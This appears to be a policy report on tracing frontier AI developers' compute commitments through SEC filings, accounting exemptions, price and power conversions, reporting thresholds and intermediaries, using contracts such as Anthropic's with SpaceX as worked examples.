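| Supplier | What its SEC filings contained by July 2026 | Was Anthropic named? |
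|---|---|---|
| Google | Only a total cloud backlog in the hundreds of billions of dollars | No |
| Amazon | An "amended commercial arrangement", with no amount, in the report for the quarter to 31 March 2026 | Yes |
| Broadcom | A $29 billion guarantee of the debt that financed leased chips | No, only "a customer" |
| SpaceX | Payments of $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 | Yes |
| TeraWulf | A 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, with delivery from late 2027 | Yes |
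| CoreWeave | No mention of the contract | No |

The largest contracts are among the hardest to find, because even $100 billion over several years is a modest part of Google's or Amazon's business. Amazon's report gives the $8.0 billion it had invested in Anthropic through convertible notes, but no amount for the compute. TeraWulf is much smaller, so a single lease matters to its investors. Its filing includes the megawatts, which Anthropic's S-1 omitted. Broadcom's customer is easy to identify only because Broadcom named Anthropic in a press release about the same financing.

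SpaceX's contract is the only one in the table for which both sides have published a total or enough detail to estimate one. SpaceX's prospectus gives 36 monthly payments of $1.25 billion, from June 2026 to May 2029, which total $45 billion. Anthropic's October S-1 gives a maximum of $120.5 billion. The companies most likely enlarged the deal after SpaceX wrote its prospectus, since the amounts in Anthropic's September draft imply about $85 billion for SpaceX. An official who had only SpaceX's prospectus would have recorded little more than a third of the later maximum.

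Anthropic's $30 billion Azure commitment of November 2025 is harder to trace in Microsoft's disclosures. It should be included in Microsoft's remaining performance obligations (RPO) for December, and TechCrunch reports that Microsoft credited Anthropic with helping to raise its bookings that quarter. But $30 billion would be less than 5% of the $625 billion total, and OpenAI made a much larger commitment in the same quarter.

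Microsoft's and Anthropic's figures might also be matched for the quarter to September 2026, when Microsoft signed what AlphaSense describes as "a large Azure commitment". AlphaSense's summary does not name the customer, but it may be Anthropic, whose minimum payments to Microsoft rose by $13.5 billion between its September draft and its October S-1. The increase could instead come from a contract signed after 30 September, which would not enter Microsoft's RPO until the next quarter.

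CoreWeave announced its agreement with Anthropic, reportedly worth about $6.8 billion, in a press release on 10 April 2026. Cape Fear Advisors searched the full text of CoreWeave's 2026 SEC filings and found no mention of Anthropic. The claim that the filings omit the deal rests on this one search, which predates CoreWeave's report for the June quarter and would miss any passage that referred to Anthropic only as a customer. Still, an omission would be unsurprising, because the deal is less than 7% of CoreWeave's backlog.

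Somebody who already knows about the Anthropic contract may be able to see it in CoreWeave's totals. CoreWeave's backlog rose by about $4.6 billion between the end of March and the end of June, and its revenue for that quarter was $2.58 billion. If nearly all of that revenue came out of the backlog, new contracts must have added about $7.2 billion, which is close to the reported value of the Anthropic deal. The match could be a coincidence, since CoreWeave might have signed the deal in March and announced it in April, or signed other contracts while reducing its estimates for old ones. Without the press release, readers of the quarterly totals would have had no reason to connect the increase with Anthropic.

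## How short and cancellable contracts drop out of the record

US accounting rules let companies leave most contracts of a year or less out of the disclosures described so far. A longer contract can drop out too if the parties may cancel it early, because accountants generally count only the period in which both sides are bound. For example, Anthropic's contract with SpaceX runs into 2029 and could cost Anthropic as much as $120.5 billion, but under the terms that SpaceX published in June 2026, either company could have ended it by early November.

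### The one-year exemptions

A provider may leave a contract out of its remaining performance obligations (RPO) if it has an "original expected duration of one year or less". The accounting firm PwC calls this exemption a practical expedient, meaning an optional shortcut. Deloitte's *ASC 606 Is Here*, a survey from 2018, when the current revenue rules were new, found that most companies in its sample used several such shortcuts, most commonly those for RPO.

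A customer may keep a lease off its balance sheet if the lease lasts 12 months or less and the customer is not reasonably certain to exercise an option to buy the equipment. The customer then treats the rent as an ordinary expense. For a service contract, the rules on unconditional purchase obligations apply only while more than a year of a non-cancellable term remains.

These rules count the year from different points. RPO depends on the contract's original length, so a three-year contract stays in the provider's figure until the provider has delivered the last of the service. The rule on purchase obligations depends on the time remaining, so the same contract can disappear from the customer's required disclosures in its final year, when all the chips may be installed and running.

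The exemptions save companies work and deprive investors of little information. A company may have thousands of short contracts, and the revenue or expense from each will appear in its accounts within about a year. A customer committed for only a few months cannot owe years of payments if its business fails. The rules on purchase obligations date from 1981, when accountants were concerned about companies that committed to many years of payments for the use of a pipeline or plant and kept those commitments off their balance sheets.

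Cancellation rights can make a contract shorter in the accounts than its stated term. Under the revenue rules, a contract lasts as long as both sides have enforceable rights and obligations. If either side can leave on 90 days' notice without a substantial penalty, the contract generally counts only up to the earliest date it could end. The lease rules similarly exclude any months after both sides become free to leave with little or no penalty. But if only the customer can leave, the lease includes the months the customer is reasonably certain to stay.

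### Three years or 90 days

Anthropic announced on 6 May 2026 that it would use all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. The announcement gave no price, length or exit terms. SpaceX disclosed these two weeks later in its prospectus, in a passage that Willison (2026) reproduces. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee for May and June 2026, and either party could terminate on 90 days' notice. The figure in the headline of Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) is based on the full term.

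Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, described the same arrangement on 28 May as a 180-day lease and said that SpaceX had asked for the short term (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*). According to the final prospectus of 12 June, the parties could give their 90 days' notice only after an initial three months, which helps explain the 180 days. Over those six months or so, Anthropic would have paid at most $7.5 billion, a sixth of the amount in the headline.

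The companies then enlarged the deal. The October terms in the table come from Anthropic's S-1, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). The amounts payable before the earliest exit are estimates based on the published terms.

| | June 2026 terms | October 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
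| Total if neither side leaves | About $45 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| Earliest exit | Early November 2026 | Between April and June 2027 |
| Payable before the earliest exit | At most $7.5 billion | About $12–22 billion from December 2026, plus earlier fees |

The October terms cover more than one agreement, with non-cancellable periods that end in January and March 2027. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) calculates that the agreements could end from late April and late June, while Cape Fear Advisors gives early April and the end of May. These dates differ because Anthropic stated only the months in which the non-cancellable periods end. Anthropic expects to pay the full fee from December 2026, so it owes four months of fees ($12.4 billion) if all the agreements end at the start of April and seven months ($21.7 billion) if they all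 last until the end of June. The actual amount is between these two figures and depends on how the companies divided the capacity among the agreements.

The final end date is uncertain too. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic's payments would not reach the $120.5 billion maximum until the second half of 2029, after the May 2029 end date in the June terms. Either the companies extended the contract, or the maximum includes between $5.8 billion and $18.75 billion that Anthropic would not spend.

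### How each company reports the contract

SpaceX's published figure for contracted sales covers only the non-cancellable period of its agreements and excludes future revenue that SpaceX or the customer could cancel (Perera, 2026, *THE CAPITAL RECOVERY CLOCK*). In August 2026 this figure was $14.1 billion for all of SpaceX's cloud agreements, less than a third of the $45 billion that Anthropic alone would have paid over the full term of its agreement.

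The exit clause also helped SpaceX keep the contract itself out of the public record. The SEC had asked SpaceX about the rule that requires companies to file contracts on which their business substantially depends. SpaceX replied that it could easily give the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. It also called the 90-day exit "inconsistent with the substantial dependence requirement", Cape Fear Advisors reports.

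In the quarter to September, a single customer, which SpaceX calls "Customer B", provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue, or about $5.0 billion. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) notes that Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic, citing a person familiar with the matter. The amount is consistent with this, as it averages $1.68 billion a month, between the June and October rates. Cape Fear Advisors found that SpaceX had not named Anthropic in any filing between its June prospectus and the end of October. SpaceX now describes its cloud contracts as "typically three years and terminable by either party upon 90 days' notice".

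Anthropic's S-1 gives the maximum and the exit terms together, but it is less clear how much of the contract its $895.4 billion total includes. According to National Law Review, purchase commitments make up about $314–320 billion of that total. The minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft add up to $276.2 billion, which leaves far too little for another $120.5 billion, even allowing for what Anthropic had already paid.

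Anthropic most likely counts the SpaceX contract only up to its earliest exit, which leaves perhaps $80–100 billion out of the total. The contract could instead be among the leases, since Anthropic has the whole of Colossus 1. But counting the full term there would add $9.3 billion of cancellable payments for July to September 2027 alone, and Radar Digital's breakdown has only $4.3 billion of terminable or conditional payments for the whole year to 30 September 2027.

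Outside analysts have instead counted cancellable contracts at full value. InterCapital (2026) lists $145 billion of disclosed compute commitments for Anthropic, including the full $45 billion from the June SpaceX terms, though it mentions the exit clause elsewhere. Almost a third of the $145 billion therefore came from a contract that either side could soon leave.

Neither method is reliable as a forecast. According to an unconfirmed summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts, which circulated on X on 11 November, the contract would not continue beyond mid-2027. Infobae reports that Musk replied that SpaceX was willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite to happen. There were no reports of a cancellation notice. An official who recorded the full term will have overstated it by about two years if the contract ends in mid-2027, and one who recorded only the firm period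 will have missed most of the compute if it continues.

### Two developers with the same chips

The records of two developers can differ widely even when their compute is identical. In an invented example, Alder and Birch each use 100,000 chips for three years at $20,000 per chip per year, so each pays $6 billion in total. Alder signs one three-year contract. Birch signs an 11-month contract, then two more and a final three-month one, each only when the previous contract runs out.

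| Record | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's RPO at signature | $6 billion | Can be zero |
| Provider's RPO after one year | $4 billion | Can be zero |
| Developer's balance sheet at the start, if the contract is a lease | $6 billion, less a discount for later payments | Can be zero |
| Developer's required purchase obligations at signature, if the contract is for services | $6 billion | None |
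| The same after two and a half years | None, because only six months remain | None |
| Chips in use throughout | 100,000 | 100,000 |

The table assumes that Alder's contract meets the other conditions for disclosure and that the companies use every exemption they can. Both developers' spending would still appear in their accounts as they used the chips. If Birch published accounts, it might also have to mention the contract when it explained its cash needs to investors. But an official who looked only at forward commitments would see $6 billion for Alder and nothing for Birch.

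Birch's contracts also have to be separate. If it signed them all on the same day with the same provider, accountants would probably treat them as a single contract. If it had a right to renew its lease and was reasonably certain to do so, the renewal period would count towards the length of the lease. These rules make deliberate avoidance harder, but they don't help when Birch really is free to leave every 11 months.

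Birch's approach would deter many developers because the provider could raise the price or give the chips to someone else at each renewal, which is a serious risk during a shortage. A developer is therefore unlikely to choose short contracts just to keep its commitments out of its provider's RPO. SpaceX's request for a short term suggests that large short commitments can arise for ordinary commercial reasons, without any intent to hide compute.

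### Why a short contract can matter to a safety regulator

An investor can safely give Birch less attention because it owes so little beyond the current contract. But a safety regulator wants to know what Birch could build with 100,000 chips, and 11 months is long enough to train a model. Meta, for example, used about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, on up to 16,384 H100 chips. Running all of those chips at 40% of their peak speed, the training would take a little over two months.

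Birch has about six times as many chips. If they are H100s, which each peak at about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and Birch also achieves 40% of that peak, together they perform 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second. They would reach the 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at which the EU presumes systemic risk in about three days. In 90 days, the length of SpaceX's notice period, they would reach about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Birch could therefore train a very large model and let the contract expire before a disclosure rule for contracts longer than a year applied to it.

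The model would also outlast the contract. After 11 months, Birch has no further obligation to the provider, and the provider can rent the chips to somebody else. But Birch still has the model, which it can copy, sell or run on far fewer chips. A thief could steal it years later. A safety regulator therefore still has reason to keep track of the contract after it expires, even though an investor can ignore it.

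A cancellation right creates a different concern, because the compute may pass to another developer. SpaceX trains its own Grok models and, according to Willison's passage, was training Grok 5 at Colossus II while renting out capacity there. If SpaceX gave Anthropic notice, control of hundreds of thousands of chips could move from one leading developer to another in about three months. A regulator that recorded only the May 2029 end date would have no reason to expect this.

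Short contracts may be less important to record than long ones. They give less warning, since a developer may sign one only weeks before it gets the chips, and they may have nothing to do with training. Anthropic said that the SpaceX capacity would improve service for Claude subscribers, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* (2026). However, in the shared pool that Tom's Hardware describes, extra chips for subscribers can free other chips for training.

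### Exempting contracts by length, amount or rolling total

A government that collected data on compute commitments would still need some exemption, because ordinary businesses sign many cloud contracts. It could exempt contracts of a year or less, as the accounting rules do, or contracts for less than a set amount of compute. Or it could add up each customer's contracts over any 12 months and exempt customers with a small total.

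To compare these rules, suppose the second and third rules both set the amount at 10,000 chip-months, where a chip-month is one chip for one month. At the price in the example, that costs about $17 million. H100s running at 40% of peak speed would perform roughly 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in that many chip-months. The table applies each rule to Alder, Birch and two other customers. One is a start-up that rents 64 chips for three years. The other is Cedar, a developer that uses 100,000 chips for three months through 40 contracts of 2,500 chips each.

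| Customer | Exempt contracts of a year or less | Exempt contracts under 10,000 chip-months | Exempt customers under 10,000 chip-months in any 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | Must report | Exempt | Exempt |
| Alder | Must report | Must report | Must report |
| Birch | Exempt | Must report | Must report |
| Cedar | Exempt | Exempt | Must report |

Length is the easiest test to apply, since a provider can read the dates in the contract without working out how much compute it covers. But it makes the wrong customers report. The start-up has to report a $3.8 million contract, while Birch can use nearly 1,600 times as many chips without reporting anything. Large clouds routinely offer ordinary businesses a discount for a three-year reservation, so many small customers would have to report unless the government also exempted contracts below a certain amount.

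A government that used contract length to decide what must be reported would also have to define length. If it used the stated term, the SpaceX contract would have been reportable from the beginning. If it used the non-cancellable period, the June version would have been exempt, because that period was about six months. The second definition could encourage companies to add exit clauses that neither side expected to use.

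An exemption by amount fits a safety regulator's purpose better because it exempts the start-up but not Birch. The US remote-access rule of November 2026 sets a threshold of this kind, at 12 million TPP. The amount has to be measured over a period, however. A limit of 10,000 chips at any one time would exempt a developer that ran 9,000 chips for a year, even though it would use 108,000 chip-months, more than ten times the amount in the table.

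Cedar could avoid a per-contract limit by dividing its order. Chips in different cities would be less useful for training one large model, because they have to exchange data constantly. But Cedar could also split the chips in a single building across several contracts, or use scattered chips for experiments and for serving customers. Cedar might also divide its order without intending to avoid the limit, since a developer may take whatever batches it can find when chips are scarce.

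US banking rules deal with a similar problem. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 and add together smaller transactions that they know one person made on the same day. Splitting up a transaction to avoid the report is also a crime. A rolling total for compute would work similarly over a longer period. It would have to include on-demand rental, or a developer near the reporting threshold could stop signing contracts and rent by the hour.

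No single provider can calculate the total. If Cedar buys from eight providers, each sees about 37,500 chip-months, and with 40 providers each would see only 7,500. A regulator could ask providers to report much smaller contracts and add them up itself, but this would again cover many of the small customers that the exemption was meant to spare. It would be less burdensome to make the developer keep the tally and report all its contracts once it passes the limit. A company that spends $1 million a year on compute would know that it was far below the limit without counting chip-months. Providers could separately report any single contract above the limit, which would let the regulator check the largest entries, but the regulator would still depend on developers like Cedar to add up the small ones honestly.

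## Turning contract values into amounts of compute

A reporting threshold in chip-months or FLOP works only if someone can tell how much compute a contract covers. Most published contracts give a sum of money, and a few give megawatts. An official can divide the money by the hourly price of a chip to get chip-hours, or divide the megawatts by the power each chip needs to get the number of chips. The arithmetic is simple, but companies often keep the inputs secret, and a wrong guess can easily double the result.

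### From money to chips

A month has about 730 hours, so a monthly payment buys this many chips:

Chips = monthly payment ÷ (price per chip-hour × 730)

A month also has about 2.63 million seconds, so the chips perform this much work:

FLOP per month = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × 2.63 million

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that the chips reach on average.

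Anthropic's original SpaceX contract set a fee of $1.25 billion a month. If that fee rented H100s at $2.50 an hour, each chip would cost $1,825 a month, and the fee would cover about 685,000 of them. At 40% utilisation, they would perform about 7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP a month, roughly 70 times the training compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk. At $4 an hour, the same fee would cover about 428,000 chips, which would perform about 4.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP a month.

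### Which price to use

Prices for the same chip vary widely. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) found H100s for rent in July at $1.38 to $12.29 an hour. The highest prices are hyperscalers' posted on-demand rates, such as Google Cloud's, which works out at about $11.06.

Posted prices are a poor guide to what a large developer pays, because large customers negotiate privately. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* introduces a price index based on a monthly survey of more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers, which the research firm checks against actual transactions. On this index, the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Prices may have kept rising after that. The *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, a reference guide to rental prices, lists two other H100 indices at about $2.64 in late May, after one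 of them had jumped to about $3.20.

The table converts $1.25 billion a month at these prices, assuming 40% utilisation.

| Price per H100-hour | Where the price comes from | H100s | FLOP per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.70 | One-year contracts, October 2025 | 1,007,000 | 1.1 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
| $2.35 | One-year contracts, March 2026 | 729,000 | 7.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| $2.64 | Two price indices, late May 2026 | 649,000 | 6.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
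| $11.06 | Google Cloud's posted price, July 2026 | 155,000 | 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

An official who used Google's posted price would get about a fifth of the compute that the March contract price implies.

Even the contract prices may not apply to the largest deals. SemiAnalysis reports that AI developers dominate the market for four- and five-year contracts, but it makes only its one-year H100 index public and sells the rest to subscribers. A developer that signed a five-year contract in October 2025 may also still be paying a price from before the shortage.

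### Comparing the results with real chip counts

SpaceX's contract with Anthropic is one of the few that can be used to test this conversion, because SpaceX published both the fee and the number of chips. According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX's final prospectus listed about 325,000 Nvidia chips for $1.25 billion a month. Dividing that fee by the March price of an H100 gives 729,000 H100s, more than twice as many chips.

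Much of the difference arises because many of SpaceX's chips are faster than H100s. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that by the end of 2025 Colossus 1 held 200,000 Hopper chips, the same generation as the H100, and 30,000 chips from the next generation, Blackwell. Together they equal about 276,000 H100s in computing power. If the other 95,000 chips in the contract are Blackwells at Colossus II, each equals about 2.5 H100s, and Anthropic gets roughly 520,000 H100-equivalents in total. The estimate of 729,000 would then be about 40% too high.

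Dividing the fee by the real chip count gives a price of about $5.30 per chip-hour, or $3.30 per H100-equivalent. That is well above the market prices in the table. Anthropic may have paid extra for a contract it could leave within months, or for a large block of chips during a shortage. The fee also covers general-purpose processors, "exabyte-scale storage" and high-speed networking, according to a passage from the prospectus quoted by robonomics in *SpaceX*.

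Google has also agreed to rent chips from SpaceX. Epoch AI reports a fee of $920 million a month for 110,000 chips from October 2026. It presumes that the chips are Blackwells, which would make them equal to about 280,000 H100s. On that assumption, Google would pay about $4.50 per H100-equivalent per hour, over a third more than Anthropic did under the June terms. Using the March price would again overestimate the compute, by about 90%.

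These implied prices can help estimate how much compute the enlarged Anthropic contract covers. The contract costs about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, which would buy between 940,000 and 1.29 million H100-equivalents at $3.30 to $4.50 an hour. Epoch AI expects Colossus II to reach about 1.8 million H100-equivalents by early 2027, which would bring the total with Colossus 1 to about 2.1 million. That would be enough for Anthropic, Google and SpaceX's own models. At the March market price of $2.35, Anthropic would get 1.8 million and Google most of the remainder, leaving SpaceX almost nothing for Grok. The market price is therefore probably too low for this contract, assuming that all of Anthropic's chips are at the two Colossus sites.

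### From power to chips

A data centre's electricity runs more than the chips. Each chip sits in a server with processors, memory and fans, and the servers need networking and storage equipment. All of this together draws what engineers call IT power. The building also needs power for cooling and loses some in its electrical equipment. The ratio of the facility's total power to its IT power is its power usage effectiveness (PUE), and Epoch AI considers values from 1.1 to 1.7. The formula is:

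Chips = facility power ÷ (PUE × IT watts per chip)

If the contract already states IT power, the PUE drops out.

An H100 server draws 1,275 watts per chip, and Epoch AI adds about 14% for other IT equipment, for a total of 1,453 watts. If the 300 megawatts at Colossus 1 are IT power, that is enough for about 206,000 H100s, close to the 220,000 chips that Anthropic announced. If the 300 megawatts cover the whole facility and the PUE is 1.3, the estimate falls to 159,000. Estimating chips from power can therefore work better than estimating them from contract value, but only when the reader knows whether a company is reporting IT power or facility power.

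The amount of compute also depends on the chip model. The table uses Epoch AI's figures for 100 megawatts of IT power. The GB200 is a Blackwell chip, and Trainium2 is a model of Amazon's Trainium.

| Chip | IT watts per chip | Chips in 100 megawatts | H100-equivalents in 100 megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,453 | 69,000 | 69,000 |
| Trainium2 | 871 | 115,000 | 75,000 |
| GB200 | 2,090 | 48,000 | 121,000 |

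A site full of Trainium2 chips would have more than twice as many chips as a GB200 site of the same size but only about 60% of the computing power. The watts-per-chip figures are fairly reliable for Nvidia's chips. SemiAnalysis equates 100 megawatts with about 48,000 GB300s, a later Blackwell model, and Epoch AI's inputs give about 45,000. Amazon has not published specifications for its Trainium2 servers, so their power draw is less certain.

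*How AI is powered* (Better Data Center Project, 2026) cites a report that Anthropic had contracted 15 gigawatts in total by October 2026. With the mix of chips that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic had at the end of 2025, this would be about 13 million H100-equivalents. It could be 18 million if all the chips were GB200s, or 10 million with the 2025 mix if the 15 gigawatts includes cooling at a PUE of 1.3. All three are at least eight times Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025. But Better Data Center Project could match only 5.9 to 9.6 gigawatts to specific sites, so much of the capacity may still lack a known location.

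### How much each unknown matters

The next table starts from $1.25 billion a month at the March price and changes one assumption at a time. The last row changes several together.

| Assumption | H100s | FLOP per month |
|---|---|---|
| $2.35 an hour, all chips delivered, 40% utilisation | 729,000 | 7.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| The negotiated price is $4 | 428,000 | 4.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| A fifth of the payment is for other services | 583,000 | 6.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
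| The provider has delivered only half the chips | 364,000 | 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Utilisation is 30% | 729,000 | 5.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Utilisation is 50% | 729,000 | 9.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| $4, a fifth for other services, half delivered, 30% utilisation | 171,000 | 1.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

Errors in the same direction multiply, so four fairly ordinary mistakes could make an estimate more than five times too high.

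Mistaking the chip's generation can cause a large error in the compute estimate or almost none. In SemiAnalysis's survey for August 2025, which Epoch AI uses, an hour cost $1.30 on an H100 and $3.30 on a GB200. Since a GB200 has about 2.5 times the computing power, the price per H100-equivalent was about the same. An official who confused the two would have got the number of chips badly wrong but the amount of compute right. In early March 2026, however, the B200, another Blackwell chip, cost only $0.28 an hour more than the much slower H200, according to Ornn price index figures cited by the investor Tunguz. At those prices, a B200 provided roughly twice as much compute per dollar as an H200. Six weeks later, the B200's price had more than doubled to $4.95 an hour, $1.80 more than the H200's.

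In multi-year contracts, the largest errors come from not knowing the delivery schedule. A reader who knows only the total value and the dates has to spread the payments evenly. For the hypothetical 30,000-chip contract, this would give an estimate of 20,000 chips in every year, although the developer was due to have 10,000 in the first year and 30,000 in the third.

The same problem arises with Meta's contract with CoreWeave, which is worth $14.2 billion through 2031. Epoch AI averages this to about $2.3 billion a year. But CoreWeave's report for the first quarter of 2026 listed two customers that each accounted for more than 10% of revenue, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta must therefore have paid at an annual rate of no more than about $800 million, roughly a third of the average. The uncertainty is explicit in the terms of Google's contract with SpaceX. Cape Fear Advisors reports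 in *SpaceX, Adding It Up* that payment depended on SpaceX delivering the 110,000 chips by 30 September, and that Google could take fewer before then.

Utilisation affects only the amount of work, but even an accurate utilisation rate gives the wrong amount if it is applied to the wrong peak speed. The FLOP figures in the tables use the H100's peak speed with 16-bit numbers, about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. Its peak with 8-bit numbers is about twice that. Epoch AI compares chips by their 8-bit speed, so a reader who multiplied its H100-equivalents by that speed and kept the 40% utilisation would get about twice as many FLOP.

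Peak speed also does not show how well a chip runs models for customers, which depends on its memory and its links to other chips as well. In November 2026, Epoch AI published a separate index for inference that takes these into account.

### Epoch AI's estimates of developers' compute

Epoch AI has applied both routes to OpenAI, which disclosed 0.2 gigawatts of compute at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and about 1.9 at the end of 2025. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes each year's additions matched the mix of chips Nvidia had recently sold. It converts the power of each chip type into a number of chips and adds up their computing power. This gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025.

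Epoch AI then estimated the same quantity from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud compute, which was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Because OpenAI used far more compute in December than in January, Epoch AI estimated the rate of spending at the end of each year and divided it by rental prices at the time. For the end of 2025, this gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents, 6% less than the estimate from power. For the end of 2024, the estimate from spending was about a third higher than the estimate from power.

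All these estimates come with ranges. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that its models draw thousands of combinations of plausible inputs, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. The published figure is the median result, and the range contains the middle 90% of results. The ranges involve some guesswork because Epoch AI has to choose how uncertain each input is. For example, it assumes a 90% chance that OpenAI's gigawatts are IT power. If the gigawatts also cover cooling, the estimate for 2025 falls to just over 1 million.

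The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Developer | Median | 90% range | Main evidence | Who owns the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Power that OpenAI disclosed | Almost entirely cloud providers |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chips, times a guessed share | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | A rival's estimate of Anthropic's power | Almost entirely cloud providers |
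| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chips, times a guessed share | Mostly Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 | Chip counts at Colossus | Mostly SpaceX |

SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is SpaceX's AI developer. Its figure is slightly higher than the 615,000 in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because SpaceX has published the number of chips at its sites. For DeepMind, Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, that about 3.4 million of these were installed and running, and that DeepMind had 46% of the running chips. DeepMind's share could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two thirds, which explains most of the range for DeepMind.

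The estimate for Anthropic rests on weaker evidence than the one for OpenAI. The power figure of 1.4 gigawatts comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors, and OpenAI may have been biased in describing a rival. The memo puts Anthropic at about three quarters of OpenAI's power, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud compute in 2025. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Trainium and TPU chips. An estimate of the chips at two Amazon sites gives some independent support, with 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents of Trainium for Anthropic, before counting any Nvidia chips or TPUs.

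Epoch AI also estimates compute from the supply side, by estimating how many chips exist. For Nvidia, it splits the company's revenue among chip models, then divides each model's share by its price. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* expresses the most confidence in the Nvidia estimates and the least in those for Trainium. This approach can cover compute that nobody has traced to a building. By contrast, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) listed more than 500 systems from public data and estimated that they contained only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

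Because chips take time to install, the amount of compute sold exceeds the amount that is usable. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the world had about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used roughly 20–30% of the total.

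The total can change quickly. In its most recent sales estimates, Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second quarter and more than OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025.

### Owned and rented compute

Epoch AI records who owns AI chips and who uses them in separate datasets. *AI Chip Owners* assigns each chip to the company that owns it, so a TPU that Anthropic rents from Google counts as Google's. Epoch AI calculates that, by this measure, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The dataset on users assigns the rented TPU to Anthropic and excludes it from DeepMind's total. Adding figures across the two datasets could therefore count the same chip twice.

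Epoch AI's estimates for Meta and SpaceXAI come closest to separating a developer's owned compute from its rented compute. Epoch AI attributes about 892,000 H100-equivalents of Meta Superintelligence Labs' total to Meta's own chips and 91,000 to rented ones, though the rented amount could range from zero to 279,000. For SpaceXAI, it attributes about 554,000 to Colossus and 61,000 to a category that combines cloud rental with other sites.

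Microsoft and Amazon sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their own clouds, and it is unclear whether the chips that run the models there count as the developer's compute. Epoch AI includes these chips for Anthropic, which pays for them, but not for OpenAI, which does not pay for them. It estimates that this choice could change either developer's total by 10–25%.

### What a company would have to report

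A government could avoid most of these problems by asking how many chips of each model are due on each date, since it would then need neither the price nor the power. It could convert the answer into whatever unit a rule uses. For example, the threshold of 12 million TPP in the US remote-access rule is about 760 H100s. The company would also have to state whether it has exclusive use of the chips for the whole month, because a chip that is available to it half the time provides half the compute.

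Some contracts specify only money or power, so the parties may not know the number of chips when they sign. The company would then need to report different facts:

- For a sum of money, the payments due in each period, the price per hour for each chip model, and the part of the payment that covers other services.
- For an amount of power, whether it is IT power or the facility's total, the expected PUE, the chip models the company plans to install, and the date when each block of power becomes available.

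If the company has not chosen the chips, a government would have to record a range and ask again at delivery.

Nobody can report utilisation in advance. When a contract is signed, a government could calculate only the most work the chips could do in a month, by assuming that they always ran at peak speed. If utilisation turned out to be 40%, this maximum would be two and a half times the actual amount, which would have to come from later usage records.

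## Resellers, lessors and other intermediaries

Even with an exact count of chips, a government cannot tell whose models will run on them, because the company that signs for the chips may rent them to somebody else. An intermediary is any party between the owner of the chips and the developer that uses them, such as a reseller, which buys access and sells it on. Companies that own leased chips or the buildings that house them can also spread the record of one developer's compute across several companies, though they are not intermediaries in this sense.

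### What each company in the chain knows

When a hyperscaler rents chips from a neocloud to serve a developer, the hyperscaler knows who the developer is, what it ordered and what it pays. The neocloud knows where the machines are and how much power they draw, but its only customer in the deal is the hyperscaler. A government that wanted to know how much compute the developer had at a particular site would need records from both.

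A reseller may own no machines, but it knows how much access it has bought and who pays its invoices. If one of those customers resells the access, the reseller may know no more about the developer using it than the chips' owner does.

A financing vehicle is a company that investors set up to own chips and lease them out. It has good records of the hardware because its lenders want to know that the chips exist before lending money to buy them. It has much less reason to ask which models the chips train, as long as the lessee pays the rent. A data-centre landlord knows how much power the building has and when the tenant can move in, but it may not know which chips the tenant will install, and the tenant may sublet.

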